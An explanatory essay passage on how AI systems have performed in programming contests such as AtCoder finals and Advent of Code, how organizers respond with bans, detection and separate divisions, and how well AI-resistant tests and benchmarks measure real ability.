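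The model led for most of the contest, but the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, overtook it near the end. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) reports that he finished with about 1.81 trillion points to the model's 1.65 trillion, a lead of 9.5%. The model beat everyone else. Tom's Hardware's *Polish programmer beats OpenAI's custom AI in 10-hour marathon* reports that Dębiak had slept only about ten hours in three days, so fatigue, which doesn't affect the model, may have lowered his score.

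Five months later, ALE-Agent, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI, won AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, one of AtCoder's regular online contests. It entered with special permission and finished ahead of 804 people. During the four-hour contest, it called GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro almost 4,800 times, and the run cost about $1,300.

Contestants had to plan production in a factory where some machines made apples and others made more machines. At each of 500 steps, the program could invest in one part of the factory, and an early choice could affect everything afterwards. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be difficult for language models. He thought a high score would require building a good plan with a greedy method, which takes the most promising choice at each step. He expected this to take insight from experiments that models usually lacked.

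ALE-Agent won without showing that insight. It combined a greedy method with simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a solution and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. Most contestants know this technique, but the agent also made changes that rebuilt large parts of the plan at once, which Nochide hadn't anticipated. He found no sign in the logs of the reasoning he had expected, and thought people were still better at the greedy part of the problem.

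A recurring problem with tests built around a model's weakness is that even if the setter is right that models are bad at a certain step, a model may still get a good score without doing that step. Opus 4.5 made Hume's transposition unnecessary, and the agents in the Brainfuck tests used Python to generate the Brainfuck.

ALE-Agent's results across contests gave it an estimated rating of 2592, which would have placed it 66th among active users, so one victory doesn't show that it was the best contestant. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* describes an earlier version that came 21st among more than 1,000 people in May 2025. That version could revise its program about 100 times in four hours, while a person might manage a dozen. It did worse in two-week contests and on problems that didn't suit simulated annealing. A longer contest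 on a different kind of problem therefore seemed a reasonable way to favor people.

### The finals of July 2026

According to Understanding AI, the organizers chose a problem for the next heuristic final that was intended to help people succeed. AtCoder's contest page doesn't explain the choice. According to its rules, the contest ran over two days instead of ten hours, with no submissions between 22:00 and 08:00. This let the finalists sleep, but only submissions were barred, so a system that kept computing overnight could have gained ten hours on a finalist who went to bed.

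AtCoder offered an extra 600,000 yen to anyone who finished first and beat OpenAI's system. In AtCoder's profiles of the finalists, *【AWTF2026】Heuristic_English* (2026), the Georgian contestant nikaj gives his aim as "Not letting AI win". Another finalist, yosupo, who had come second to Sakana's agent in December, says he now counts ChatGPT Pro among the programmers he respects.

OpenAI's system won easily. Dębiak told Understanding AI that people would probably need at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict. A longer contest might still favor people, but each extra day makes it harder to run and more tiring for contestants. A company could hardly ask job applicants to take a week-long test to show they are better than a model.

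The algorithm final took place the next day. It lasted 420 minutes, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm(Open Contest)* (2026), and its five problems required exact solutions. Dębiak said AtCoder's problems for these finals required a lot of thought but relatively little code. OpenAI's system solved all five, even though such problems should reduce the advantage of a system that can write programs quickly.

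In tests on earlier contests, the system had usually finished every problem in less than an hour, and it solved A, B and C about as quickly this time. But after two hours it had made several unsuccessful attempts at D and E. It solved D after about three hours and E later, The Decoder reports. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said these two were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen before.

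The human finalists and the system found different problems hard. None of the 12 finalists solved C or E, although the system finished C quickly. The best human score of 4,300 points is possible only by solving A, B and D, so at least one person solved D, which took the system three hours. A setter might use such differences to find problems that suit people better. D is the closest example in this final, but the system still solved it with more time.

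The contests continued to rank people after OpenAI's wins and the olympiad score that Ginsburg and his colleagues achieved with NVIDIA's system a month later. AtCoder called OpenAI's entry an exhibition match and made finishing first and defeating the AI separate conditions for the extra prize, so a finalist could win the contest without beating the system.

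## How programming contests have responded

AtCoder could keep its exhibition match separate from the contest because it knew which entry came from OpenAI. Organizers of open online contests rarely know who or what wrote a submission. Most have changed their rules and rankings, and have resisted calls to write problems that models can't solve.

### Advent of Code and its leaderboard

Advent of Code has released a daily programming puzzle every December since 2015. The puzzles follow a story about Christmas elves, and each has a second part that appears only after the participant solves the first. Participants get different input data, run their own programs on it and submit only the answer. Eric Wastl, who created the contest, promises that every puzzle has a solution that runs in at most 15 seconds on ten-year-old hardware. The puzzles suit a range of skill levels and generally get harder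 during the month.

Until 2024, Advent of Code ranked the fastest solvers on a public leaderboard. Each part of a puzzle was worth a star, and the first person to get a star earned 100 points, the second 99, down to 1 point for the 100th (Advent of Code, 2024). An easy puzzle therefore counted as much as a hard one, which helped anyone with a program that could solve only the easy ones.

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, the day before that year's first Advent of Code puzzle. Heslin (2023), in *ChatGPT and the Advent of Code Leaderboard*, recalls that ChatGPT's solutions beat the fastest people for the first few days, but that it did worse once the puzzles had longer rules and larger inputs. He considered setting a secret minimum time for each puzzle and rejecting any answer that arrived sooner. But a long minimum would shut out some fast people, and a cheater could get around a short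 one by waiting before submitting.

In 2023 Wastl asked people not to let AI solve a puzzle for them until that day's leaderboard had filled, since the leaderboards were for human competitors. He could only ask because, as Heslin points out, the site cannot check how anyone gets an answer.

A year later, *LLMs do Advent of Code 2024*, an experiment posted on the forum The Motte, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on each puzzle. The experimenter ran the models' programs on the input and reported the results back, but didn't help with the reasoning. Of the 24 days with two parts, Claude finished 15 and GPT-4o finished 11. Claude also solved the first part on six other days.

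The experimenter judged difficulty by how long the leaderboard took to fill. In 2024 it filled within ten minutes on 13 days, and Claude solved the puzzles from all of those days and from two harder ones. In 2023 ChatGPT had failed even some of the easy puzzles. The experimenter thought the 2024 puzzles were unusually easy, since the leaderboard had filled within ten minutes on only six days in 2023. But people submitting answers from models would also have made it fill faster, so the fill times can't show whether the puzzles were easier or the models were better.

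Some of the failures had little to do with difficult algorithms. The second part of day 14 asked when a group of moving robots would first form a picture of a Christmas tree, but didn't say what the tree looked like. People weren't told either, but they could draw the robots' positions and look for a tree. Neither model picked out likely pictures and asked the experimenter to check them, though either could have.

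The day 15 puzzle resembled Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse one at a time. The puzzle allowed several boxes to move together, but both models kept writing programs that moved only one, a limit that wasn't in the puzzle statement. On day 9, Claude succeeded with a program so slow that a slightly larger input would have kept it running for hours.

A model didn't need to solve the hard puzzles to do well on the leaderboard. Claude earned 37 stars in this experiment, including the single star available on day 25. Anyone who submitted those answers fast enough to average 19th place would have scored 3,034 points, just above the 3,025 of that year's winner. In *Do Coding Bots Mean the End of Coding Interviews*, Smith quotes the programmer Roman Elizarov's rough guess, which nobody could check, that AI had driven about 80% of the entries in the 2024 top 100.

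Wastl removed the global leaderboard in 2025 because, he says, it had become one of the largest sources of stress for him, the site's infrastructure and many users. People took it too seriously, some attacked the site by flooding it with traffic, and many wrongly decided they were bad programmers because others were faster. He also says people went far outside the spirit of the contest, which could include using AI, but he doesn't mention AI in his explanation. AI may have contributed to his decision, but the reasons he gives would have applied without it.

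Wastl also cut the event from 25 days to 12 because building the puzzles took up so much of his free time. Private leaderboards remain, and the people who run them decide whether members may use AI. In the FAQ, he tells people not to use AI on the puzzles, comparing it to sending a friend to the gym in your place. He writes that he designs the puzzles to interest people, and that "no consideration is made for whether AI can or cannot solve a puzzle". The 2025 FAQ had the same wording.

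Changing the scoring would have been another option. The *Unofficial Leaderboard for Advent of Code* multiplied the points for each star by the median time people took to earn it, so the winner got 300 points if the median was 300 seconds and 3,000 if it was 3,000 seconds. Easy puzzles therefore counted for less, and a puzzle also lost weight if answers from models lowered its median time. This scoring could protect the ranking only as long as models failed the hard puzzles.

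In December 2025, Claude solved all 12 days of Advent of Code for Armin Ronacher, who had no time to do the puzzles himself that year. *Advent of Slop* (Claude, 2025), a guest post Ronacher had the model write for his blog, recounts the run, and Ronacher himself describes the setup at the end. Claude used a web browser to read each puzzle and fetch the input, and Ronacher restarted it, usually once a day.

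The last puzzle asked whether sets of odd shapes would fit into given regions, a kind of problem that no known method always solves quickly. Claude first wrote a full search. When Ronacher later asked for all the solutions together to run in under a second, Claude examined the inputs and found that comparing total areas was enough.

Sigurdsson (2026) wrote in *Code like a Viking* on 2 December that AI made the new puzzles far too easy and took all the fun out of them. Only the first puzzles were out by then, and those are usually the easiest. He then invented, with Claude's help, a programming language in which every program must be Icelandic verse with correct meter and alliteration. This made the task harder for him without Wastl having to change the puzzles.

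### The problem setter's dilemma

The idea of testing every puzzle on models first is at least three years old. In a comment on Mac's post *Advent of Code 2023's new AI/LLM Policy*, one user proposed checking all the puzzles on GPT-4 and trying to make them unsolvable for it. Another replied that such puzzles were few and getting fewer, and that they would shut out newer programmers.

In 2024, this policy would have removed every two-part puzzle that Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished, leaving nine of the 24. All of days 1 to 11 would have been dropped, so a beginner's first puzzle would have been day 12. In 2025, using Ronacher's Claude as the filter would have removed every puzzle.

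The setters could have kept more puzzles by making the statements vaguer, but that would have made the puzzles worse for people. The Christmas tree puzzle stopped both models because it didn't say what to look for, so people had to guess too. The altered Sokoban was better designed because its rules were clear to anyone who read them carefully. It worked because the models relied on the familiar game, and setters can't expect later models to make the same mistake.

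Um_nik, one of the strongest contestants on Codeforces, is the site's best-known opponent of screening. In September 2024 he wrote that competitive programming "should be fun for HUMANS, not inaccessible to AI". He gave the example of a much-loved easy problem that is solved by just printing the input. The fun is in realizing this, and he asked whether Codeforces should ban the problem because a machine could guess the answer.

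His critics pointed out that some people take part for more than the pleasure of solving problems. One wrote that solving three problems in a round for lower-rated contestants had once placed him around 2,000th and raised his rating by 100 points. A year later, solving three placed him around 4,000th and his rating fell, although he thought he had improved. Cheating may not explain the whole drop, because the number of entrants and the difficulty of the problems also change. But as he said, cheaters can push someone in the middle down hundreds of places, while they hardly affect someone near the top.

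The case for screening became stronger in October 2025, after Codeforces Global Round 29, which Um_nik coordinated. More people solved problem G, worth 4,500 points, than problem F, worth 3,000. In *AI has ruined this contest, especially for Div. 1 contestants*, SirOcylder (2025) called G "tailor-made for language models" because it needed a mathematical argument and only a few lines of code.

Contestants can see how many people have solved each problem, and many assumed G was easy. Um_nik thought the worst effect of the cheating was that honest people skipped F, and sometimes E, to work on G. One of them commented that he had done this and regretted it.

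He still didn't want problems designed to defeat models, and wrote that the site's rules for authors and coordinators contained nothing about it. A commenter claimed that coordinators had rejected interesting ideas because AI could solve them. Someone replied that this was out of date by a year or two. A coordinator said he had never rejected a problem for that reason: "I wouldn't know which problems are AI-proof, to be honest." Um_nik advised contestants to trust their own judgment of a problem's difficulty and, if the numbers looked odd, to check who had solved it.

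That advice leaves contestants to find out during the round what the organizers could have learned beforehand by running G through a few models. The organizers could then have kept G and hidden the solve counts, or at least warned contestants not to rely on them. This kind of screening doesn't remove any easy problems, but the organizers would have to send an unpublished problem to a model's provider, and a contestant might use a stronger model than the ones the organizers tested.

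Choosing problems to favor people has a poor record so far, as AtCoder's 2026 heuristic final showed.

### Bans and detection on Codeforces

In September 2024 Codeforces founder MikeMirzayanov restricted the use of AI in the site's contests because models that had recently struggled with the simplest tasks were improving so fast. The rule covers everyone taking part in a rated round while it is running, including unofficial participants. They may use AI freely for practice.

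Codeforces looks for cheating much as it did before. *Rule Restricting the Use of AI* (MikeMirzayanov, 2024) treats matching submissions from two contestants as evidence of cheating if the code wasn't publicly available before the round. This catches people who share a solution and some who get the same answer from a model. But a model can write the same method in many different ways, and SirOcylder complained that the filters miss lightly reworded code.

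A commenter on Um_nik's post described a form of cheating that comparing programs can't catch. A contestant reaches a problem that he has an even chance of solving, asks a chatbot on his phone for the idea, and writes the program himself. The code matches his usual style, and the result is unsurprising for his rating. The commenter added that evidence of cheating builds up faster in chess because every game contains many moves.

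Statistics help little here because honest contestants also have lucky streaks. If an honest contestant has an even chance of solving one such problem per round, the chance of doing so five rounds in a row is 1 in 32. Among 10,000 honest contestants, about 310 would have such a streak, and a site that banned everyone with one would punish them all. Requiring ten in a row would reduce that number to about 10, but a cheater's rating would rise in the meantime, so his results would look more normal for his new level.

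Codeforces removed many of the suspicious solutions to problem G, and the ratings were later corrected. Commenters said the site seemed to have thrown out every accepted solution from low-rated accounts. One person, who asked that their reply not be treated as an official comment, called some of the methods very questionable and thought there might have been several false positives. A low-rated contestant who really had solved G would have had trouble proving it.

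In *Goodbye 2025*, ink65536 (2026) reports that he rose from 3,141st to 3,017th place when Codeforces removed cheaters after its last round of 2025. The site had therefore disqualified 124 of the 3,140 accounts ranked above him, or 3.9%. He attributed all 124 cases to AI, but the change in his rank doesn't show how anyone cheated. The figure also leaves out cheaters who weren't caught and includes any honest contestants disqualified by mistake.

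Users have suggested requiring a verified phone number, hiding text in problem statements to mislead models, and asking for a short written justification of each hard solution. Phone checks would make it harder for banned users to return, but would exclude people who can't or don't want to provide a number. Contestants can avoid the hidden text by typing the problem in their own words, and a model can write the justifications.

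### AtCoder's rules

AtCoder has changed its rules on generative AI several times. It now bans generative AI almost completely in its algorithm contests, which require exact solutions. AtCoder (2025) lets contestants use it only to translate the problem, with a fixed prompt that forbids summaries and hints. This exception keeps the contests open to people who can't read the original statement. Contestants may search the internet, but must avoid looking at any AI summary above the results.

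AtCoder first extended the ban to AI code completion in October 2025. It explains in *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC* that it could find no clear line between acceptable and unacceptable suggestions, and that a tool might suggest something clever that the contestant didn't want. A contestant can also write a comment describing what the program should do and let the tool turn it into code.

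Its heuristic contests first took the opposite position. In *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC*, AtCoder welcomed AI as a tool for human creativity and banned only the automatic generation and selection of large numbers of programs. By the summer of 2026 this distinction was no longer clear in practice. AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) reports that some ordinary chat services, given a standard prompt, would write a program, then repeatedly test and improve it on their own. A contestant could therefore break the rule unintentionally.

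AtCoder banned generative AI in its short heuristic contests too, with a few exceptions, from 29 August 2026. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) gives two reasons: models could now do so much of the thinking and experimenting that the contestant's own work mattered less, and people on more expensive plans could get better models and more attempts. The table compares the two sets of rules.

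| Use during a contest | Algorithm contests | Short heuristic contests |
|---|---|---|
| Translating the problem with the set prompt | Allowed | Allowed |
| AI code completion | Banned | Allowed in three named products |
| Converting code to another language | Banned | Allowed only for tools the contest supplies |
| Asking for ideas, code or debugging | Banned | Banned |

AtCoder allows code completion in its heuristic contests because they require much more code and because completion tools respond immediately, without reasoning at length about the problem. The comment trick also works in these contests, so the exception depends on the tools staying weak.

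Enforcement depends heavily on participants' honesty. AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC and ARC* describes competitive programming as a competition based on the participants' conscience, and says the restrictions are meant to protect the "joy of thinking through solutions". If AtCoder detects many clear violations, it may take legal action or block whole groups of users from certain contests, which could also exclude honest members.

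LakeCTF, a computer security contest at the Swiss university EPFL, banned almost all use of language models after every team in its final had asked for something to be done. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* calls it sensible to allow only free models, or to allow AI but not agents, but prefers a rule that everyone understands, partly to avoid bad feeling about who used what. AtCoder's experience with its heuristic contests supports that choice, because a rule about how people may use a model can stop making sense when the model's default behavior changes.

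### Onsite finals and separate divisions

A ban is much easier to enforce when everyone is in the same room. A commenter on Um_nik's post thought offline events were the only way to stop cheating, though a very creative person might still cheat there. In another Codeforces discussion, started by di_z in 2024, a user wanted more in-person contests and a worldwide rating based on them, with Codeforces becoming a place to discuss problems.

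In-person contests give the most trustworthy ranking of people but admit far fewer of them. A student with an internet connection can enter an online round for free, without a visa or a plane ticket. Organizers also usually need online rounds to decide whom to invite, so a cheater can still take someone else's place in the final.

Livestreaming is a cheaper form of supervision. The 2024 Advent of Code experimenter suggested that people serious about the leaderboard stream themselves, as speedrunners do when they compete to finish video games as fast as possible. This would work best for a small group at the top, since somebody has to watch the recordings. Contestants would have to broadcast themselves at home, and they could still use a model on a phone outside the picture.

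AtCoder plans to split its long heuristic contests into a Human Only Division, which bans generative AI, and a With AI Division, where AtCoder assumes contestants will use it. These contests are harder to supervise because they last for days. AtCoder hasn't announced a date for the split. People who enjoy directing models would no longer have to hide it, and nobody would have to compete against them without AI. But the Human Only Division would need the same enforcement as any other ban, especially if its ranking carried more prestige.

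Allowing AI for everyone would end the need to detect it. It would also let every contestant score at least as well as the AI does alone, as in Hume's hiring test. Money would matter more, since few students could afford to run an agent like Sakana's.

AtCoder may eventually deal with the cost of AI by offering its own AI service, with the same limited credit for each contestant, and banning all others. It expects writing large programs without AI to become rarer, and doesn't want to tighten its rules each time models improve. The service would make spending more equal among people who follow the rules, but AtCoder would still need some enforcement because someone who secretly used a better model would have an advantage.

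### Two competitions that stopped in November 2026

The Atari Homebrew Awards honored new games that hobbyists write for old Atari machines. GamesRadar+'s *"Flood of new AI games" kills retro homebrew competition* (2026) reports that the host, James of ZeroPage Homebrew, canceled the ninth awards. Some developers had begun to release several games a week with the help of AI, and he struggled to keep up.

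James wanted to reward only people who had coded their own games, but he couldn't decide whether to allow a little generated code or some AI testing. Developers also had no standard way of reporting how much AI they had used. Chalk (2026), in *AI kills another coding competition*, says the awards "are no more", but James wrote that he was suspending them for this year and hoped to continue in the future.

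The Australian STEM Videogame Challenge has closed permanently after 12 years. PC Gamer's *Educational game dev program cancelled because students were submitting games made entirely with AI* reported the decision on 10 November. School students entered alone or in teams of up to four and submitted a game on a set theme, with a design document and a short trailer.

Cathy Zemaitis of ACER, the organization behind the challenge, said generative AI had made it harder to judge what students had made themselves and had moved the program away from its original purpose. Parrish (2026), in *Student Game Development Competition Shut Down Because Kids Kept Submitting AI Slop*, quotes a parent whose son had met friends regularly for several years to work on their entries. The parent said the competition had given the son confidence and made him feel part of a wider community.

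The remedies available to programming contests would have been hard to apply to either competition, because both judged finished games. A contest organizer can watch someone solve problems for five hours, but nobody can supervise a team that builds a game at home over weeks or months. The design document and trailer couldn't show who had done the work either, because a model can help produce those too. ACER could have brought students together to make a game in a day, but that would have excluded those who couldn't travel and replaced the long shared project that the parent valued.

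## Whether a resistant test still measures what matters

Making a test resistant can remove what people valued in it, as a one-day version of ACER's game challenge would have done. If setters can't keep models away from the test, each problem must be one that models fail, that people can solve in the time allowed, and that calls on the ability the test is supposed to measure.

### How the overlap shrinks

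The table follows an invented pool of 100 problems over three years, during which the best model improves. The figures are only an illustration.

| Kind of problem | In the pool | Model fails, year 1 | Model fails, year 2 | Model fails, year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People solve it in time, resembles the work | 40 | 24 | 8 | 1 |
| People solve it in time, unlike the work | 20 | 16 | 10 | 5 |
| Takes people too long, resembles the work | 25 | 24 | 18 | 9 |
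| Takes people too long, unlike the work | 15 | 15 | 13 | 8 |
| All problems | 100 | 79 | 49 | 23 |

The setter has 24 usable problems in the first year and eight in the second. Eight problems make a poor test, because a score near 50% has a standard error of about 18 points. In the third year the model still fails 23 of the 100 problems, but only one of those meets the other two conditions, and its answer key could easily be faulty.

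If the model had improved equally on all four kinds of problem, about seven usable problems would have remained in the third year. A faster decline is more likely, because problems that people finish in an hour or two are usually easier than those that take weeks, and developers have the most reason to train models on work that customers pay for.

A test setter who runs out of usable problems can give up one of the conditions. Anthropic gave up some realism in its current hiring puzzles, as ARC-AGI did from the start. An evaluator of models can drop the time limit and use problems that take people weeks, if someone can check the answers. A setter can also keep realistic problems that models solve, and either supervise the candidates or accept that scores will bunch near the top.

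### What benchmark makers show about validity

Many benchmarks have doubtful construct validity even when nobody has tried to make them resistant. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed benchmarks from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. They narrowed 46,114 papers to 522 by searching for mentions of benchmarks and language models and screening the results with a model. Then 29 experts checked those papers, kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

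About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of concepts that researchers define in conflicting ways. Only 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

Some of the problems come from reusing tests written for people. For example, when a mathematics exam doesn't allow calculators, its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on that exam may not predict how it handles larger numbers.

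The percentages are approximate. When two experts labeled the same 46 papers, their average agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The most recent papers are from 2024, and only 5.7% of the benchmarks, about 25, concerned writing code.

A setter can check whether a resistant test has drifted away from its subject by comparing its scores with those from other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two long-standing criteria. Scores from tests of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree less with scores from tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). The simplest mathematical model treats a score as partly ability and partly something peculiar to the test:

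score = λ × ability + remainder

If scores and ability are on standardized scales and the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their λ values. Two tests, each with λ = 0.9, would correlate at 0.81. If strange rules lowered one test's λ to 0.5, the correlation would fall to 0.45, even if that test had become much harder.

Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so almost any two benchmarks will correlate across several model generations. Comparing models released around the same time is a stricter check, but it leaves few to compare.

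### Code that passes tests but fails review

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified resemble valued work much more closely than contest problems, but the automated grader measures only part of that work. METR (2026) had four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 patches by five models, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch or ask for changes. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, without knowing which ones came from people.

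The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had merged all of them. METR treated this as the highest rate a model could reach, so a model with a merge rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below their scores from the automated grader (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points before it.

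Some patches failed review because of their style or because they ignored the project's standards. Others broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Claude models, so a project that chose a model by its test score alone might have had to rework more patches.

The models had no chance to revise their patches, but METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. It also found that merge rates had risen 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, though the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that were the best available when they were released.

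METR also had the maintainers review 31 patches, covering 27 tasks, that had failed the automated tests. The grader had rejected a valid patch on only one task. OpenAI's audit found a much higher rate, but it looked only at tasks that o3 kept failing. METR's sample of 27 tasks is also small enough that the true rate could be almost 20%.

Both studies point to a drawback of using real work. OpenAI notes that these issues and patches often came out of long discussions between people, which the benchmark leaves out so that a program can grade the tasks.

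### Finding a method and writing the program

Contest problems have complete statements, but a single score still combines the ability to find a fast enough method with the ability to turn it into a working program. In *Idea First, Code Later*, Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) separated the two abilities using 83 problems from regional ICPC contests and university exams. They chose contests that the major programming sites do not host, which should reduce contamination.

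Each of 19 models wrote a program first from the problem alone, then from the problem and its own written plan, and finally from the problem and the setter's or a tester's explanation of the method. The table gives pass@1.

| Model | Problem only | With its own plan | With the expert's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 68.7% | 83.1% |
| o3 | 51.8% | 45.8% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 45.8% | 72.3% |
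| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 19.3% | 48.2% |
| Average of 19 models | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.7% |

Writing a plan first made no difference to the models' average score, while the expert's plan raised it by 14.5 points. Models therefore failed many problems because they hadn't found a correct method. But they still failed most problems when given the expert's plan, and Hadhoud and colleagues attribute those failures to implementation. Some may instead be due to steps missing from the plan, since an explanation written for contestants can leave steps for the reader to work out.

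The expert's plan also changed the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved seven fewer problems than o3 without the plan and seven more with it. The score with the plan is more relevant to someone choosing a model to implement a programmer's designs, while the ordinary contest score is more relevant to someone who wants the model to invent the design.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are out of date, but the two abilities remain distinct. Setters can make a problem harder by hiding the method better or by requiring a longer, more intricate program. If they choose whichever current models handle worse, they may change what the contest measures.

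### Tests made from paid work

A benchmark can start out very hard even if nobody has selected tasks that models fail. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, bought most of their 240 projects from freelancers, who supplied the brief, the input files and the work they had delivered. The projects include games, building designs, product designs and data analysis. The freelancers had spent an average of 28.9 hours on each project (median 11.5), and the average price was $633.

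An agent receives the brief and the files. Three people then compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the majority says yes.

In October 2025 the best of six agents, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. The lowest rate was 0.8%, or two projects, so the metric could hardly rank the agents. A test can fail to separate agents because it is too hard as well as because it is too easy. Mazeika and colleagues got around this by also comparing agents in pairs to see which had come closer to finishing each project.

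Many of the failures were basic. Evaluators found corrupted files in 17.6% of the deliverables and missing or incomplete work in 35.7%, such as an eight-second video where the brief called for eight minutes. An agent could avoid some of these faults by checking its work, without becoming a better designer.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 at high effort scored 41.3%, or about 99 projects, in November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%. The standard error of the top score is about three points, so the benchmark now separates leading models well. Another rise as large as the one over the past 13 months would take the best score to about 80%.

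Tests of realistic work aren't always so hard for models when they first appear. OpenAI's GDPval, also released in the autumn of 2025, covers tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web research and administration. Mazeika and colleagues say models are already near human parity on it. Their own test uses whole projects, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

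The Remote Labor Index is also a poor guide for anyone choosing a coding model. Although it is built from paid work, it covers only 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance platform Upwork. It leaves out back-end programming because evaluators could not easily judge it on the benchmark's website, and it excludes projects that required teamwork or contact with the client.

Grading the rest is slow. Each judgment took 11.4 minutes on average, so three judgments on each of 240 projects take one agent about 137 hours. Hidden tests run in a tiny fraction of that time.

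The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is less reassuring than it looks because almost everything failed. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of the work would agree 94.2% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

### Why measurement is getting harder

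METR tries to compare models on one scale even as older tasks become too easy for them. It measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds on 50% of tasks.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the original collection of tasks was nearly saturated by March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The collection had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long people would need for them.

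Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks in November (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. But timing people on such tasks is expensive. If three people each spent 27 hours on one task, METR would pay for 81 hours of skilled work to time that task. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human times in the new collection are estimates.

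These estimates affect METR's time horizons more than the rate at which the horizons double. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's chart and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every alternative he tried. But if the human times were all wrong by as much as individual people's times typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, and a 27-hour horizon would become about 12 or 62 hours.

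The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for a model. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were barely harder for the models. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for models than moving from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

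METR also set tasks that no program can grade. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR's own use, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations. A year earlier, every model had been clearly below the bar on that task.

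The evaluation task resists current models and closely resembles work that METR needs done. But METR has only a few tasks of this kind, and an expert must judge each result, so it is hard to tell how fast models are improving. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

Automatically graded benchmarks may overstate what models can do because they leave these tasks out. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those on the companies' real work.

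The high success rate makes this comparison sensitive to bad requests. If 15% of the tasks employees assigned were impossible, a model would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his argument, and they could account for much of the gap. But real work includes unclear and impossible requests, and a benchmark with carefully checked tasks can't measure how a model handles them.

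### Skill with and without a model

An employer may want to know what candidates can do alone or what they can do with a model, and the two can differ a great deal. In the experiment by Hadhoud and colleagues, experts' plans raised GPT-5's score by 15.7 points overall and 24.1 points on the hardest third of the problems. The experts already knew the solutions, so most candidates would add less. Still, someone who finds good methods but writes code slowly could do poorly alone and very well with a model.

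Using a model can also make people slower. METR found this among open-source developers in early 2025, when the best models could already complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. Models have since improved too much for the result to describe developers today, but it is still a reason not to assume that a good programmer with a good model must be better than either one alone.

An employer could adapt METR's merge study to test aided skill by showing candidates several patches that pass the tests and asking which they would merge, and why. Hume describes a similar task, checking and simplifying Claude's code, as part of his team's work. The answers would be hard to mark, because the maintainers in the study rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had once merged. The employer could use only patches on which several reviewers agreed, but that would remove many of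 the cases that require the finest judgment.

The main reason to test people without a model is that somebody has to notice when the model is wrong. A supervised coding exam measures this ability only indirectly, because a person who could not have written a program may still be good at finding inputs that break it, and a fast coder may read other people's code carelessly.

There is little evidence on whether aided or unaided scores better predict later performance, and Hume's account of Anthropic's test doesn't settle it. An employer could give the same applicants both kinds of test, then compare the scores of those it hires with their work a year later. It would need about 85 hires for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between one test's scores and performance. Showing that one test predicts better than the other would usually take many more.

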